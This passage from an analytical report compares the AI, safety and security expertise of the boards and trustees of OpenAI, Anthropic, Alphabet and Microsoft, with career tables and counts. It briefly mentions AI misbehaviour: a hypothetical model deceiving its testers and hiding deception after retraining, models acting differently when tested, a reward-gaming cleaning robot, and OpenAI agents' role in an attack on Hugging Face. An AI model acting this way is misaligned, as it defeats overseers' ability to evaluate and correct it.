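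These criticisms require different fixes. Not For Private Gain calls for more separation between the boards, which would make the Foundation a more independent judge. But moving more directors off the company's board would not give that board a member who understands machine learning.

OpenAI could fix this without breaking its agreement. Kolter must stay off the company's board while he chairs the committee, but Christiano could become a voting member if another director gave up their vote and served only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation could also appoint another machine-learning researcher to the company's board. It chose to fill the second Foundation-only seat with a new member, so no existing director had to give up a vote at the company.

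### How the mix changed after 2023

In early November 2023, a single six-member board governed both OpenAI's nonprofit and its business. Three members worked for the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner worked on AI policy and safety at a research center at Georgetown University, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur with a post at the policy institute RAND.

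Sutskever would count as having direct experience in both machine learning and AI safety. He helped create the neural network whose success in 2012 set off the modern boom in machine learning, and in 2023 he co-led OpenAI's project on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Toner would count as having direct experience in AI safety as well as policy, because she had co-written introductions to the technical problems in AI safety. So at least two of the six directors had direct experience in machine learning or AI safety, and both had a vote. Of the two, only Toner was independent of management.

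That board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Brockman lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. In March 2024 Altman returned to the board, which also added Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI chose Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman for their experience "navigating complex regulatory environments", according to Inside Philanthropy.

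For almost nine months, from the settlement of the dispute until Kolter's arrival in August 2024, no director had direct experience in machine learning or AI safety. OpenAI released GPT-4o, then its main model, during this period. Nakasone joined the board in June 2024. Kolter was a full member of the board that governed all of OpenAI until the October 2025 recapitalisation, when he became an observer at the company.

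Ogunlesi joined in January 2025, Simo left the board for a management job at OpenAI, and Summers resigned in November 2025. After the appointment of Vélez and Vince in July 2026, three of the nine voting directors had careers in finance. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their appointment to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI appoints fintech chiefs to governance boards*, saw a wider use for them, since banking executives are used to risk controls and dealing with regulators.

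Vince's years as Goldman Sachs's chief risk officer give this some weight. A bank's chief risk officer measures how much the bank could lose and keeps traders within limits, even when a trade that would break them is profitable. A safety committee faces a similar conflict when a commercially important model fails a test. But banks can estimate risk from long records of past losses, and no comparable record exists for loss of control over AI. Vince could tell whether a company was respecting its own limits, but he would need help from someone like Kolter to judge whether those limits made sense.

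OpenAI announced the two bankers on the same day that it disclosed its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face. That was probably a coincidence, because companies usually take months to recruit directors. Fifty days later Christiano published his statement on joining the Foundation's board. He and Kolter give the Foundation two independent members with direct experience in both machine learning and AI safety. It did not have two such members in 2023, when its most accomplished researcher, Sutskever, worked for the chief executive he was supposed to oversee. But Sutskever could vote to dismiss the chief executive, while Kolter and Christiano could only try to persuade the nine directors who now have that vote.

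## What do Anthropic's directors and trustees know?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's leading safety expert, has a vote on the company's board, but he is also the chief executive whom the board oversees. None of the four independent directors or the four trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had a main job in machine learning or AI safety.

The board has seven seats but probably only six directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had chosen each of them as of 7 October. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the chair. Holders of preferred stock, the class that venture investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Anthropic did not say in its announcement that the Trust had appointed Liddell, so loops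 inferred this from the remaining seats.

The Trust's fourth seat belonged to Jay Kreps, who runs the data-software company Confluent. He resigned in May 2026 after two years. *Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart for The Information, still listed him on 18 May. The LessWrong post attributes his departure to a conflict of interest, but this is the writer's guess. The seat was still vacant on 7 October, and nobody seems to have reported a replacement by early December.

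With all seven seats filled, the Trust's directors could outvote the others four to three. The board may never split this way, but the Trust's majority exists for the rare occasion when it does. The vacancy leaves each side with three directors. Under the charter in force in October, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. Anthropic has since rewritten its charter, so that rule may have changed. If it hasn't, the Trust has given Amodei the deciding vote in an even split by leaving the seat empty.

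Investors put Razavi on the board, but since the public offering the founders' company has had most of the votes that fill her seat. She now needs the founders' support, or at least their consent, to stay.

### Ten careers under the same rule

In the table, a dash again means "none shown". The career facts come from Anthropic's announcements, press profiles and the public careers of people who were well known before they joined.

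| Member | Career evidence | Machine learning | AI safety | Security | Policy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Directors** | | | | | | |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Researcher at Baidu and Google; led research at OpenAI | Direct | Direct | – | Adjacent | Direct |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair | Risk manager at Stripe; vice-president of safety and policy at OpenAI | Adjacent | Adjacent | – | Adjacent | Direct |
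| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the venture firm Spark Capital | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Reed Hastings, lead independent director | Co-founded and ran Netflix; former president of California's State Board of Education | Adjacent | – | – | Adjacent | Direct |
| Chris Liddell | Finance chief of Microsoft, then of General Motors; deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House | – | – | – | Direct | Direct |
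| Vas Narasimhan | Physician; led drug development at Novartis and now runs the company | – | – | – | Adjacent | Direct |
| **Trustees** | | | | | | |
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; co-founded IDinsight, which tests social programmes for governments | – | – | – | Direct | Adjacent |
| Richard Fontaine | Runs the Center for a New American Security; worked at the State Department and the National Security Council | – | Adjacent | – | Direct | – |
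| Ben Bernanke | Economist; chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 | – | – | – | Direct | Adjacent |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science; advises the US government through JASON, a group of scientists | – | – | – | Adjacent | – |

Daniela Amodei is the hardest to classify. Her title at OpenAI suggests that managing AI risk was at least half of her main job, which would make her "direct" in AI safety. But a vice-president may mostly supervise researchers and handle budgets and hiring, and the rule is to use the lower level when the evidence supports two. The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires* describes her as an English literature graduate who worked briefly in politics before moving into technology. Classifying her as "direct" would add one to the first column of AI safety below but leave the second unchanged, because she is an executive.

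Hastings gets "adjacent" in machine learning because Netflix built its own system for predicting which films a customer would like. In 2006 it offered $1 million to any team that could make the predictions 10% more accurate, and paid the prize in 2009. Narasimhan gets "none" for the same reason as the bankers on OpenAI's board, although Novartis uses AI to look for drugs.

| Direct experience in | All directors (6) | Independent directors (4) | Trustees (4) |
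|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Business | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The second column includes Razavi, whose firm led a $450 million investment in Anthropic in 2023. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director can own shares and still be independent. Most of the six directors are independent by Nasdaq's definition. Neither Amodei qualifies, so the other four must all be independent.

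Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long worked on AI safety. According to Mint's *Who are Anthropic’s seven founders who became multibillionaires*, he took a doctorate in biophysics and worked at the Chinese internet company Baidu and at Google before Altman recruited him to OpenAI in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he published that year with Chris Olah, Christiano and others, lists ways a learning system could cause accidents. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could collect the reward by switching off its camera. A year later Amodei and Christiano, now the newest observer on OpenAI's board, co-authored an early paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

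The other directors can ask Amodei to explain a result, but they cannot get a second opinion from each other. Suppose he told them that a new model had misled its testers, but that the flaw was minor and retraining would remove it. Hastings or Liddell could ask how long the retraining would take and who had checked the result. Neither has a background that would help him tell whether retraining had removed the deception or only taught the model to hide it better.

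Narasimhan comes closest to having made comparable decisions. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Drug companies test a medicine on a few people, then on many, and often have an independent committee review the results midway, which can recommend stopping the trial. Someone with this background should notice if a team has designed a test that its product is bound to pass. But a regulator decides what evidence a drug company must produce, while an AI developer still chooses most of its own tests. Unlike drugs, AI models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. Narasimhan and Liddell are the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

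Unlike the trustees, the directors they choose can have a financial interest in Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported, citing the prospectus, that a company owned by Narasimhan and his wife had bought almost $10 million of Anthropic's preferred stock. The shares were worth about $14 million at the offering price of $83. Directors often own stock in the companies they oversee, and many investors want them to. The stake is probably worth less than Novartis pays him in a year. Still, he would lose money if a delay lowered Anthropic's share price, while the trustees who appointed him would not.

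### Three of the four stated fields

Anthropic intends the Trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but does not promise in its registration statement that the trustees will always cover all four. When it announced Bernanke's appointment in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees' expertise more loosely, as spanning a wide range of areas.

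The present trustees clearly cover three of the four. Shah covers social enterprise, since the Clinton Health Access Initiative became known for using a business skill, negotiation, to lower the price of HIV drugs in poor countries. He and Bernanke also arguably cover public policy. Fontaine covers national security and much of public policy, since he worked on foreign policy in government and for Senator John McCain before leading a defence think tank.

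The table lists Fontaine's work under policy rather than security. He could help the Trust judge whether Anthropic should sell a model to a particular government. But neither he nor anyone else on Anthropic's board or Trust has a public record of protecting networks from spies, as Nakasone did at the National Security Agency, and spies might try to copy the model.

Bernanke's experience with bank stress tests may be relevant to AI safety. In 2009 the Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how much each of the 19 largest US banks would lose in a deeper recession. They published the results for each bank and told ten banks to raise about $75 billion in total. Much of the current debate on AI evaluations is about the same choices of who designs the test, who sees the results and what a company must do if it fails. Bernanke has made these choices under pressure. However, his deep knowledge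 of finance did not let him foresee the financial crisis. In March 2007 he told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages would probably stay contained. Anthropic gave mostly economic reasons for choosing him. Daniela Amodei said that his judgement would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies.

Stubbs is the trustee most likely to fill the remaining gap, AI safety. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that he belongs to JASON, which advises the US government on defence and technology, that he uses AI tools in his research every day, and that he has written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question.

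The third is relevant to safety work. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so a scientist who repeats an analysis may get a different result, and safety testers face the same problem. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 100 attempts, a tester who tries it once has a 99% chance of seeing a refusal, but a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Someone who has thought about this problem would know to ask how many times Anthropic ran a test.

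Stubbs also has experience checking surprising results of his own. In the 1990s he belonged to one of two teams that measured distant exploding stars, expecting to find that gravity was slowing the universe's expansion. Both teams found that the expansion was speeding up, and they had to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as dust dimming the stars, before other scientists would believe them. Evaluating an AI model involves similar work, because a surprising score may come from the model or from a fault in the test.

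The evidence against counting Stubbs as an AI safety specialist is stronger. A researcher could solve the problem of reproducibility in science without ever studying how AI systems might cause serious harm, such as by deceiving their developers or helping someone make a weapon. Millions of people use AI tools every day, so doing the same does not make him a specialist. JASON reported to the Defense Department on artificial intelligence in 2017, but the public record does not seem to show that Stubbs took part.

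Anthropic did not present him as a safety specialist. In the remarks that Kahn quotes, Daniela Amodei praised his honesty and rigor, and Shah pointed to his leadership of large scientific projects. If the company had regarded him as the Trust's AI safety expert, it would likely have said so in the announcement.

Under the rule, Stubbs counts as having no AI safety experience, though a more generous reader could rate him "adjacent". Fontaine already has that rating because his think tank has run a project on the risks of military AI. Either way, no member of the Trust has done safety work as a main job.

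### Who left, and who replaced them

The Trust began with more of this expertise. Its first five trustees, whom Anthropic named in 2023, were Shah, Christiano, Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson. Christiano would count as having direct experience in machine learning and AI safety. Matheny would count as having direct experience in security and policy, and at least adjacent experience in AI safety. He was chief executive of the policy institute RAND, and had previously run IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, and founded the Georgetown center where Helen Toner worked. Bahl ran a global health charity, and Robinson led organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

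Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's work on policy. Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where evaluating Anthropic's models for the government would have conflicted with helping to choose its directors. The board lost its own specialist a month later, when Luke Muehlhauser stepped down to concentrate on his AI governance work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He had earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that began studying the dangers of advanced AI long before most universities did.

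Three people with backgrounds in AI safety or AI policy left within about six months. Each had an ordinary reason, and none publicly accused Anthropic of neglecting safety, so their departures are only weak evidence that the company drove safety experts away.

The Trust has had no member with direct AI safety experience for more than two and a half years, several times as long as OpenAI's board went without one after November 2023. Kreps joined Anthropic's board as Muehlhauser left. The Trust then went 14 months without a new trustee, until Fontaine joined in June 2025. It has since added a former judge, an economist and an astrophysicist as trustees, and Shah is the only one of the original five who remains. The four directors the Trust has chosen (Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) have all run companies or their finances.

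The judge was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had sat on California's Supreme Court and led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy institute. He had also helped lead a group of experts whose 2025 report advised California on regulating advanced AI. When he became a trustee in January 2026, he brought back some of the AI policy knowledge that the Trust had lost with Matheny. Kahn reported that Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His seat remains vacant.

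After seven months as a trustee, Cuéllar moved from a body that checks Anthropic's management to a job in management. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid annoying the people who could offer it. Having no shares does not remove that incentive, because a senior job at Anthropic is worth a great deal of money. However, companies often hire people they have come to trust, and nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic as a trustee.

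Under a rule for a similar problem in accounting, an American firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit at the firm within the previous year. It is unclear whether Anthropic's trustees have any such waiting period because, according to loops, the agreement that governs the Trust was not public in October. The trustees elect their successors, but Anthropic says they do so "in consultation with" the company, which could mean anything from informing the company to giving it a veto.

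### A governance body or a safety body?

The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He meant that its members are respected, public-spirited people who would improve the oversight of any large company. They would probably notice fraud, self-dealing or a broken promise, but they were not chosen for an ability to recognise when a model is becoming dangerous.

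This criticism is more serious because trustees affect safety mainly through their power to pick directors, and picking a good safety expert takes some knowledge of the field. The trustees could ask outside researchers for names, and perhaps they have, but nothing about their four choices for the board suggests it.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company already has plenty of technical knowledge from its founders, so trustees need independence and good judgement instead. Anthropic described the Trust as a way to give directors the right accountability and incentives, which public benefit status alone does not provide.

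Five of Anthropic's seven founders, including Dario Amodei, have direct experience in machine learning. According to The Week, Tom Brown helped build an early large language model at OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan is best known for scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. Olah studies what happens inside AI systems as they reach an answer. Sam McCandlish is responsible for the design of Anthropic's models and for policies to reduce their risks. Anthropic's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped" to be stewards of its mission, according to The Standard.

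But only two of the seven founders sit on the board. Five of the seven are machine-learning researchers, and of those only Dario Amodei is a director. The other four work for him. They have votes in the founders' company, which helps to choose three directors, but one who thought Amodei was wrong about a model would have to persuade the board from outside or go to the trustees. If two founders disagreed about what an experiment meant, a trustee would have to decide which of them to believe.

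The founders' wealth creates a second difficulty. The Week, citing Forbes, put each founder's shares at more than $20 billion after the offering. A long delay could therefore cost the people who understand the models a great deal of money, and those with no money at stake do not understand the models well. This division can work when the two groups want the same thing, but it works badly when a safety problem is expensive and the evidence is technical, which is the situation the Trust was meant for.

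Anthropic's business plan makes such a case likely. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company must use its AI to build better AI or lose to its rivals. A trustee would have to judge whether this is consistent with developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Christiano's main concern is AI systems doing AI research, but he no longer sits on the Trust, where he could have pressed the founders on that point as an equal.

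The reply also depends on the founders staying. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic indefinitely through their special share, and to be able to overrule the Trust with the employees' help. Once enough founders have left, he expects the Trust to run the company. The trustees would then have the most power when they had the fewest founders to consult. They would have to choose the directors and, through them, a chief executive who understood the technology.

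The trustees could start to fix this now by appointing safety researchers to two vacant seats, Cuéllar's on the Trust and Kreps's on the board. A researcher on the Trust could help vet every future director, and would be more useful with enough time and staff to question employees and outside experts. A researcher on the board could see its papers, vote on its decisions and challenge Amodei on technical matters. The board seat looks more urgent, since filling it would also restore the Trust's majority.

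## What expertise do the Alphabet and Microsoft boards have?

The only machine-learning researcher with a vote on Alphabet's board is Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google and still works on its AI models (at Anthropic, it is the chief executive). Five more of Alphabet's ten directors have experience adjacent to machine learning. None of Microsoft's thirteen directors has direct experience in the field. Neither Alphabet nor Microsoft has a director who has worked in AI safety or security as a main job.

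### Alphabet's ten directors

All ten directors stood for re-election in June 2026, and Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) lists the votes for each. Most of the career facts below come from the proxy statement Alphabet published that April, so they don't reflect later changes.

| Member | Career evidence | Machine learning | AI safety | Security | Policy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
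| Larry Page | Co-founded Google; chief executive of Google, then of Alphabet until 2019 | Adjacent | Adjacent | – | – | Direct |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founded Google; researched data mining at Stanford; works on Gemini | Direct | Adjacent | – | – | Direct |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive | Led Chrome and Android; has testified to Congress | Adjacent | Adjacent | – | Adjacent | Direct |
| John Hennessy, chair | Computer architect; co-founded the chip company MIPS; former president of Stanford | Adjacent | – | – | – | Adjacent |
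| Frances Arnold | Protein engineer at Caltech; co-chaired the US president's council of science advisers; has sat on biotechnology companies' boards | Adjacent | – | – | Adjacent | Adjacent |
| Martin Chávez | Doctorate on probabilistic expert systems; former chief information officer and finance chief of Goldman Sachs | Adjacent | – | Adjacent | – | Direct |
| John Doerr | Chairs the venture firm Kleiner Perkins; advised President Obama on the economy | – | – | – | Adjacent | Direct |
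| Roger Ferguson | Economist and lawyer; former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve; ran the pension company TIAA | – | – | – | Direct | Direct |
| Ram Shriram | Early executive at Netscape and Amazon; runs Sherpalo Ventures | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Robin Washington | Former finance chief of Gilead Sciences; now runs operations and finance at Salesforce | – | – | – | – | Direct |

Seats on other companies' boards count only as adjacent business experience. Shriram sits on the board of Yubico, which makes physical keys for logging in to computers, but this doesn't show that he has worked on security.

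| Direct experience in | All directors (10) | Independent directors (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 1 | 0 |
| AI safety | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 0 |
| Policy | 1 | 1 |
| Business | 8 | 5 |

Page and Brin built Google on PageRank, which scores a web page by the number and scores of the pages that link to it. PageRank follows a fixed formula and does not learn from examples, so it does not count as machine learning. Page's rating is "adjacent" because he ran a company that built machine-learning systems and bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014.

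As a doctoral student at Stanford, Brin researched data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data. His *Extracting Patterns and Relations from the World Wide Web* (1998) describes a program that started with the titles and authors of five books. It found web pages that mentioned them, identified how those pages laid out the title and author, and searched for other text with the same layout. Each new book could reveal more layouts, and the program eventually listed about 15,000 books. Brin never finished his doctorate, but he had done full-time research on a system that learned from data. He later returned to technical work at Google, whose 2023 report on Gemini lists him as a contributor.

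Brin's votes give him more power over Pichai than any outside director has, but he also takes part in the work he oversees. In a memo that journalists reported on in early 2025, he urged Gemini staff to work longer hours and complained that Google's products had too many filters. He may have been right about the filters, but a director who is pushing a team to go faster is badly placed to judge whether it is going too fast.

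### Three scientists who come close

Three of Alphabet's independent directors have scientific careers close to machine learning. Hennessy, who chairs the board, shared the 2017 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with David Patterson for work on simpler and faster processors. The 2017 edition of their textbook has a chapter on specialised chips, including those Google designed to run neural networks. Hennessy could question a request for billions of dollars' worth of chips better than almost any other director in the industry, but his work helps him much less in judging whether a model has misled its testers.

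Chávez is harder to classify. For his Stanford doctorate, finished in 1990, he worked on programs that draw conclusions from uncertain evidence, as a doctor does. Suppose one patient in 100 has a disease, and a symptom appears in 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. The chance that a patient with the symptom has the disease is (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 8%. A real system linked many diseases and symptoms, and an exact calculation could take too long to be practical, so Chávez and his colleague Gregory Cooper designed a way to estimate the answer by random sampling.

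This was research in artificial intelligence, but people usually supplied the probabilities in such systems, and the program worked out what followed from them. Under the rule, machine learning means learning from data, so Chávez gets "adjacent". The two fields were close, though, and two years later Cooper co-developed a well-known method for learning these networks from data. A more generous reader could give Chávez "direct", which would give Alphabet one independent director at that level instead of none. Chávez also gets "adjacent" in security because a bank's chief information officer is normally responsible for protecting its systems.

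Arnold won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for directed evolution, which improves enzymes by making random changes, keeping the best results and repeating the process. Machine learning can shorten the search. Varying four positions in a protein, with 20 possible amino acids at each, gives 160,000 versions, far more than most laboratories can test. Arnold's group has measured a few hundred versions, trained a model on the results and used it to choose which others to make. She supervises people who build these models, but her own field is enzymes, so her rating is also "adjacent".

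Arnold's knowledge is relevant when AI developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a question most machine-learning researchers could not answer alone. A model's advice on altering a protein may look convincing but fail in the laboratory, and Arnold has spent decades finding out which alterations work. In 2024 she and many other protein designers signed a commitment to use AI responsibly, which included buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Signing it was not research on the risk, so she gets no credit in AI safety under the rule. She is still the independent director at Alphabet with the most relevant knowledge of a specific danger from AI.

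### How Alphabet describes these directors

Each biography in Alphabet's proxy statement ends with a short list of skills. Alphabet credits Chávez, Doerr and Washington, like its founders and Pichai, with in-depth knowledge of the technology sector. It does not use that phrase for Hennessy, who won the Turing Award, or for Arnold, whose listed skills are managing a research group and having a global business perspective. Alphabet mentions Arnold's use of AI only in the account of her career.

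Alphabet's labels differ most from the rule for Washington and Arnold. Washington has spent most of her career in finance, at software and drug companies, and has no machine-learning experience under the rule. She may well know the technology industry in depth, which is all that Alphabet claims. The rule is based on the work a director did, but Alphabet's labels are based on the industry, so they understate the expertise of its scientists.

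Alphabet's directors cited the board's "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" when they opposed the shareholder proposal on their oversight of AI. In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), the Shareholder Association for Research and Education, a Canadian investor group, urged other shareholders to vote for the proposal. It could not have passed if both founders voted against it. Alphabet probably does have the most distinguished scientists on its board of the six companies, but they are distinguished for their work on chips, proteins and finance technology. None of them has worked on the risks of the models that the proposal was about.

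### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, the part of Alphabet that develops Gemini, does not appear to have its own board or council with outside members. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products, and its AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Google's Trust & Compliance Council covers the wider company. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, these councils can review the response when a model nears a danger threshold.

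Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council. He wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for much of his career, so he would have direct experience in both machine learning and AI safety. Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, co-chairs the Trust & Compliance Council and oversees the teams responsible for content policy and responsible AI development, according to Alphabet. He was a federal prosecutor before he worked for technology companies. Legg is an employee, and neither he, Walker nor Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, is an Alphabet director.

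Google has tried to bring in outsiders before. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014, but Google never published its membership. In 2016 DeepMind appointed outside reviewers for its health work, and it disbanded the panel two years later when that work moved to Google. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-person external advisory council on AI ethics. Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Google closed the council little more than a week after announcing it. DeepMind's founders also sought a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

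These failures had different causes, and the 2019 council would have been a weak check even if it had survived, because it could only advise. But Alphabet's seven independent directors are now the only outsiders with formal power over Google DeepMind, and they also oversee the rest of Alphabet.

### Microsoft's board before and after 8 December

Microsoft will hold its shareholder meeting on 8 December, according to its *Annual Meeting* (2026). Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, will serve until then. CNA's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to step down from Microsoft's board* (2026) reported in June that he would not stand again. Bishop reported that Hugh Johnston, who chairs the audit committee, is also leaving.

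Emma Walmsley withdrew later, after Microsoft had nominated her. HP (2026) announced on 4 November that she would become its chief executive in January, and Microsoft disclosed her withdrawal within a week. Microsoft said she had no disagreement with the company. HP sells computers that run Microsoft's Windows, so her new job is the likely reason she withdrew. Microsoft is leaving her seat unfilled, and ten of the eleven remaining nominees are independent, according to 凤凰网's *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (2026).

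| Member | Career evidence | Machine learning | AI safety | Security | Policy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nominees** | | | | | | |
| Satya Nadella, chair and chief executive | Led engineering for the search engine Bing, then Microsoft's cloud business | Adjacent | Adjacent | Adjacent | Adjacent | Direct |
| John Collison, new nominee | Co-founded and presides over Stripe | Adjacent | – | – | – | Direct |
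| Carmine Di Sibio | Former head of the accounting firm EY | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Teri List | Former finance chief of Gap, Dick's Sporting Goods and Kraft | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Catherine MacGregor | Runs the French energy company Engie; dealt with Belgium over its nuclear reactors | – | – | – | Adjacent | Direct |
| Mark Mason | Became finance chief of Citigroup in 2019 | – | – | – | – | Direct |
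| Sandra Peterson | Ran Bayer's crop-science business; former senior executive at Johnson & Johnson | – | – | – | Adjacent | Direct |
| Penny Pritzker | Former US commerce secretary; founded the investment firm PSP Partners | – | – | – | Direct | Direct |
| John David Rainey | Finance chief of Walmart; held the same job at PayPal and United Airlines | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Charles Scharf | Runs the bank Wells Fargo; formerly ran Visa | – | – | – | Adjacent | Direct |
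| John Stanton | Founded several mobile-phone companies | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| **Leaving on 8 December** | | | | | | |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founded LinkedIn and Inflection AI; advised the Defense Department on innovation | Adjacent | – | – | Adjacent | Direct |
| Hugh Johnston | Finance chief of Disney; formerly of PepsiCo | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Emma Walmsley | Ran the drug company GSK from 2017 to 2025 | – | – | – | Adjacent | Direct |

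| Direct experience in | Directors before the meeting (13) | Independent directors before the meeting (12) | Nominees (11) | Independent nominees (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Business | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

Nadella's levels mostly reflect what he has managed, including Bing, which uses machine learning to rank search results, and Microsoft's AI safety staff. He has also been personally involved in security. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. The next year the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that avoidable errors at Microsoft had made this possible and recommended that the chief executive and directors give direct attention to the company's security culture. Nadella told staff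 to put security ahead of other priorities and tied part of senior executives' pay to it.

Microsoft has chosen three new directors since that report: Rainey, Di Sibio and Collison. None of them has a security background. They can still demand progress reports, and perhaps they have, but a security specialist could judge whether the reported measures would have stopped the 2023 attack.

Nadella is both chief executive and chair of Microsoft, while Hennessy chairs Alphabet's board and so has much of the control over its agenda. One of four shareholder proposals at Microsoft's December meeting would separate the two roles, and the directors recommend voting against it, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026). Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement lists Peterson as lead independent director, which gives the other directors a leader, though not one with a background in AI.

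Hoffman knows the AI industry better than any other outside director at Microsoft. He sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and co-founded Inflection AI with Mustafa Suleyman in 2022. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff in 2024 to build its consumer AI products. Hoffman has mainly run and financed companies, so he is rated "adjacent" in machine learning. He helped oversee OpenAI's safety work as a director, but this does not count as safety experience under the convention for outside boards.

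His departure would have left no independent director with any machine-learning experience if Collison were not joining at the same meeting. Stripe builds models that detect payment fraud. In 2025 it said that a new model, trained on tens of billions of transactions, had raised its detection rate from 59% to 97% for one kind of attack on large businesses, in which criminals test stolen card numbers with small payments. Collison helps run Stripe, but its engineers built the model. Scharf is harder to rate, because he ran Visa from 2012 to 2016 and Visa also uses machine learning to score payments for fraud. Little in his record links him to that work, so he gets the lower level.

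Microsoft's descriptions fit some of these careers better than others. The company says Stripe's Collison brings "deep expertise in technology" (Constantin, 2026), which is accurate if it means building reliable software on a very large scale. Stripe handled $1.9 trillion in payments in 2025, according to Multiplayer.it. But a reader could easily take the phrase to cover AI research. Of the three new directors' descriptions, this one therefore departs furthest from the rule.

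Microsoft credited Rainey with "financial and digital acumen". He has held three jobs as finance chief, which fits "financial". "Digital" probably refers to PayPal, although his job there was also in finance. Microsoft (2026) said Di Sibio has "expertise in financial services, risk oversight and global client leadership", which is a fair summary of a career at an accounting firm and does not mention technology.

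### What a diversified company needs from its directors

Microsoft and Alphabet have good reason to want directors who know about more than AI. Microsoft had revenue of $331.8 billion in the year to June 2026, including $214.4 billion from its cloud businesses, according to *'Working on reducing the cost of AI-powered services'*, an article on Nadella's annual letter. It also sells office software, Windows and video games. Alphabet's directors oversee Search, YouTube, cloud computing, Waymo's driverless taxis and Wing's delivery drones, and they held eight board meetings in 2025. A seat given to an AI specialist is one fewer for someone who understands antitrust law, data centres or tax. The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic have few other businesses to oversee.

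The boards' expertise also reflects their companies' histories. Alphabet has not added a director since Chávez joined in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and its ten directors had served an average of 17 years by 2026. Microsoft's nominees have served an average of 6.8 years, but for much of that time the company relied on OpenAI for its most capable models. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence independently until October 2025. In AI, Microsoft's board mainly oversaw the purchase and resale of OpenAI's models, so it had less need for directors who could judge how to train them.

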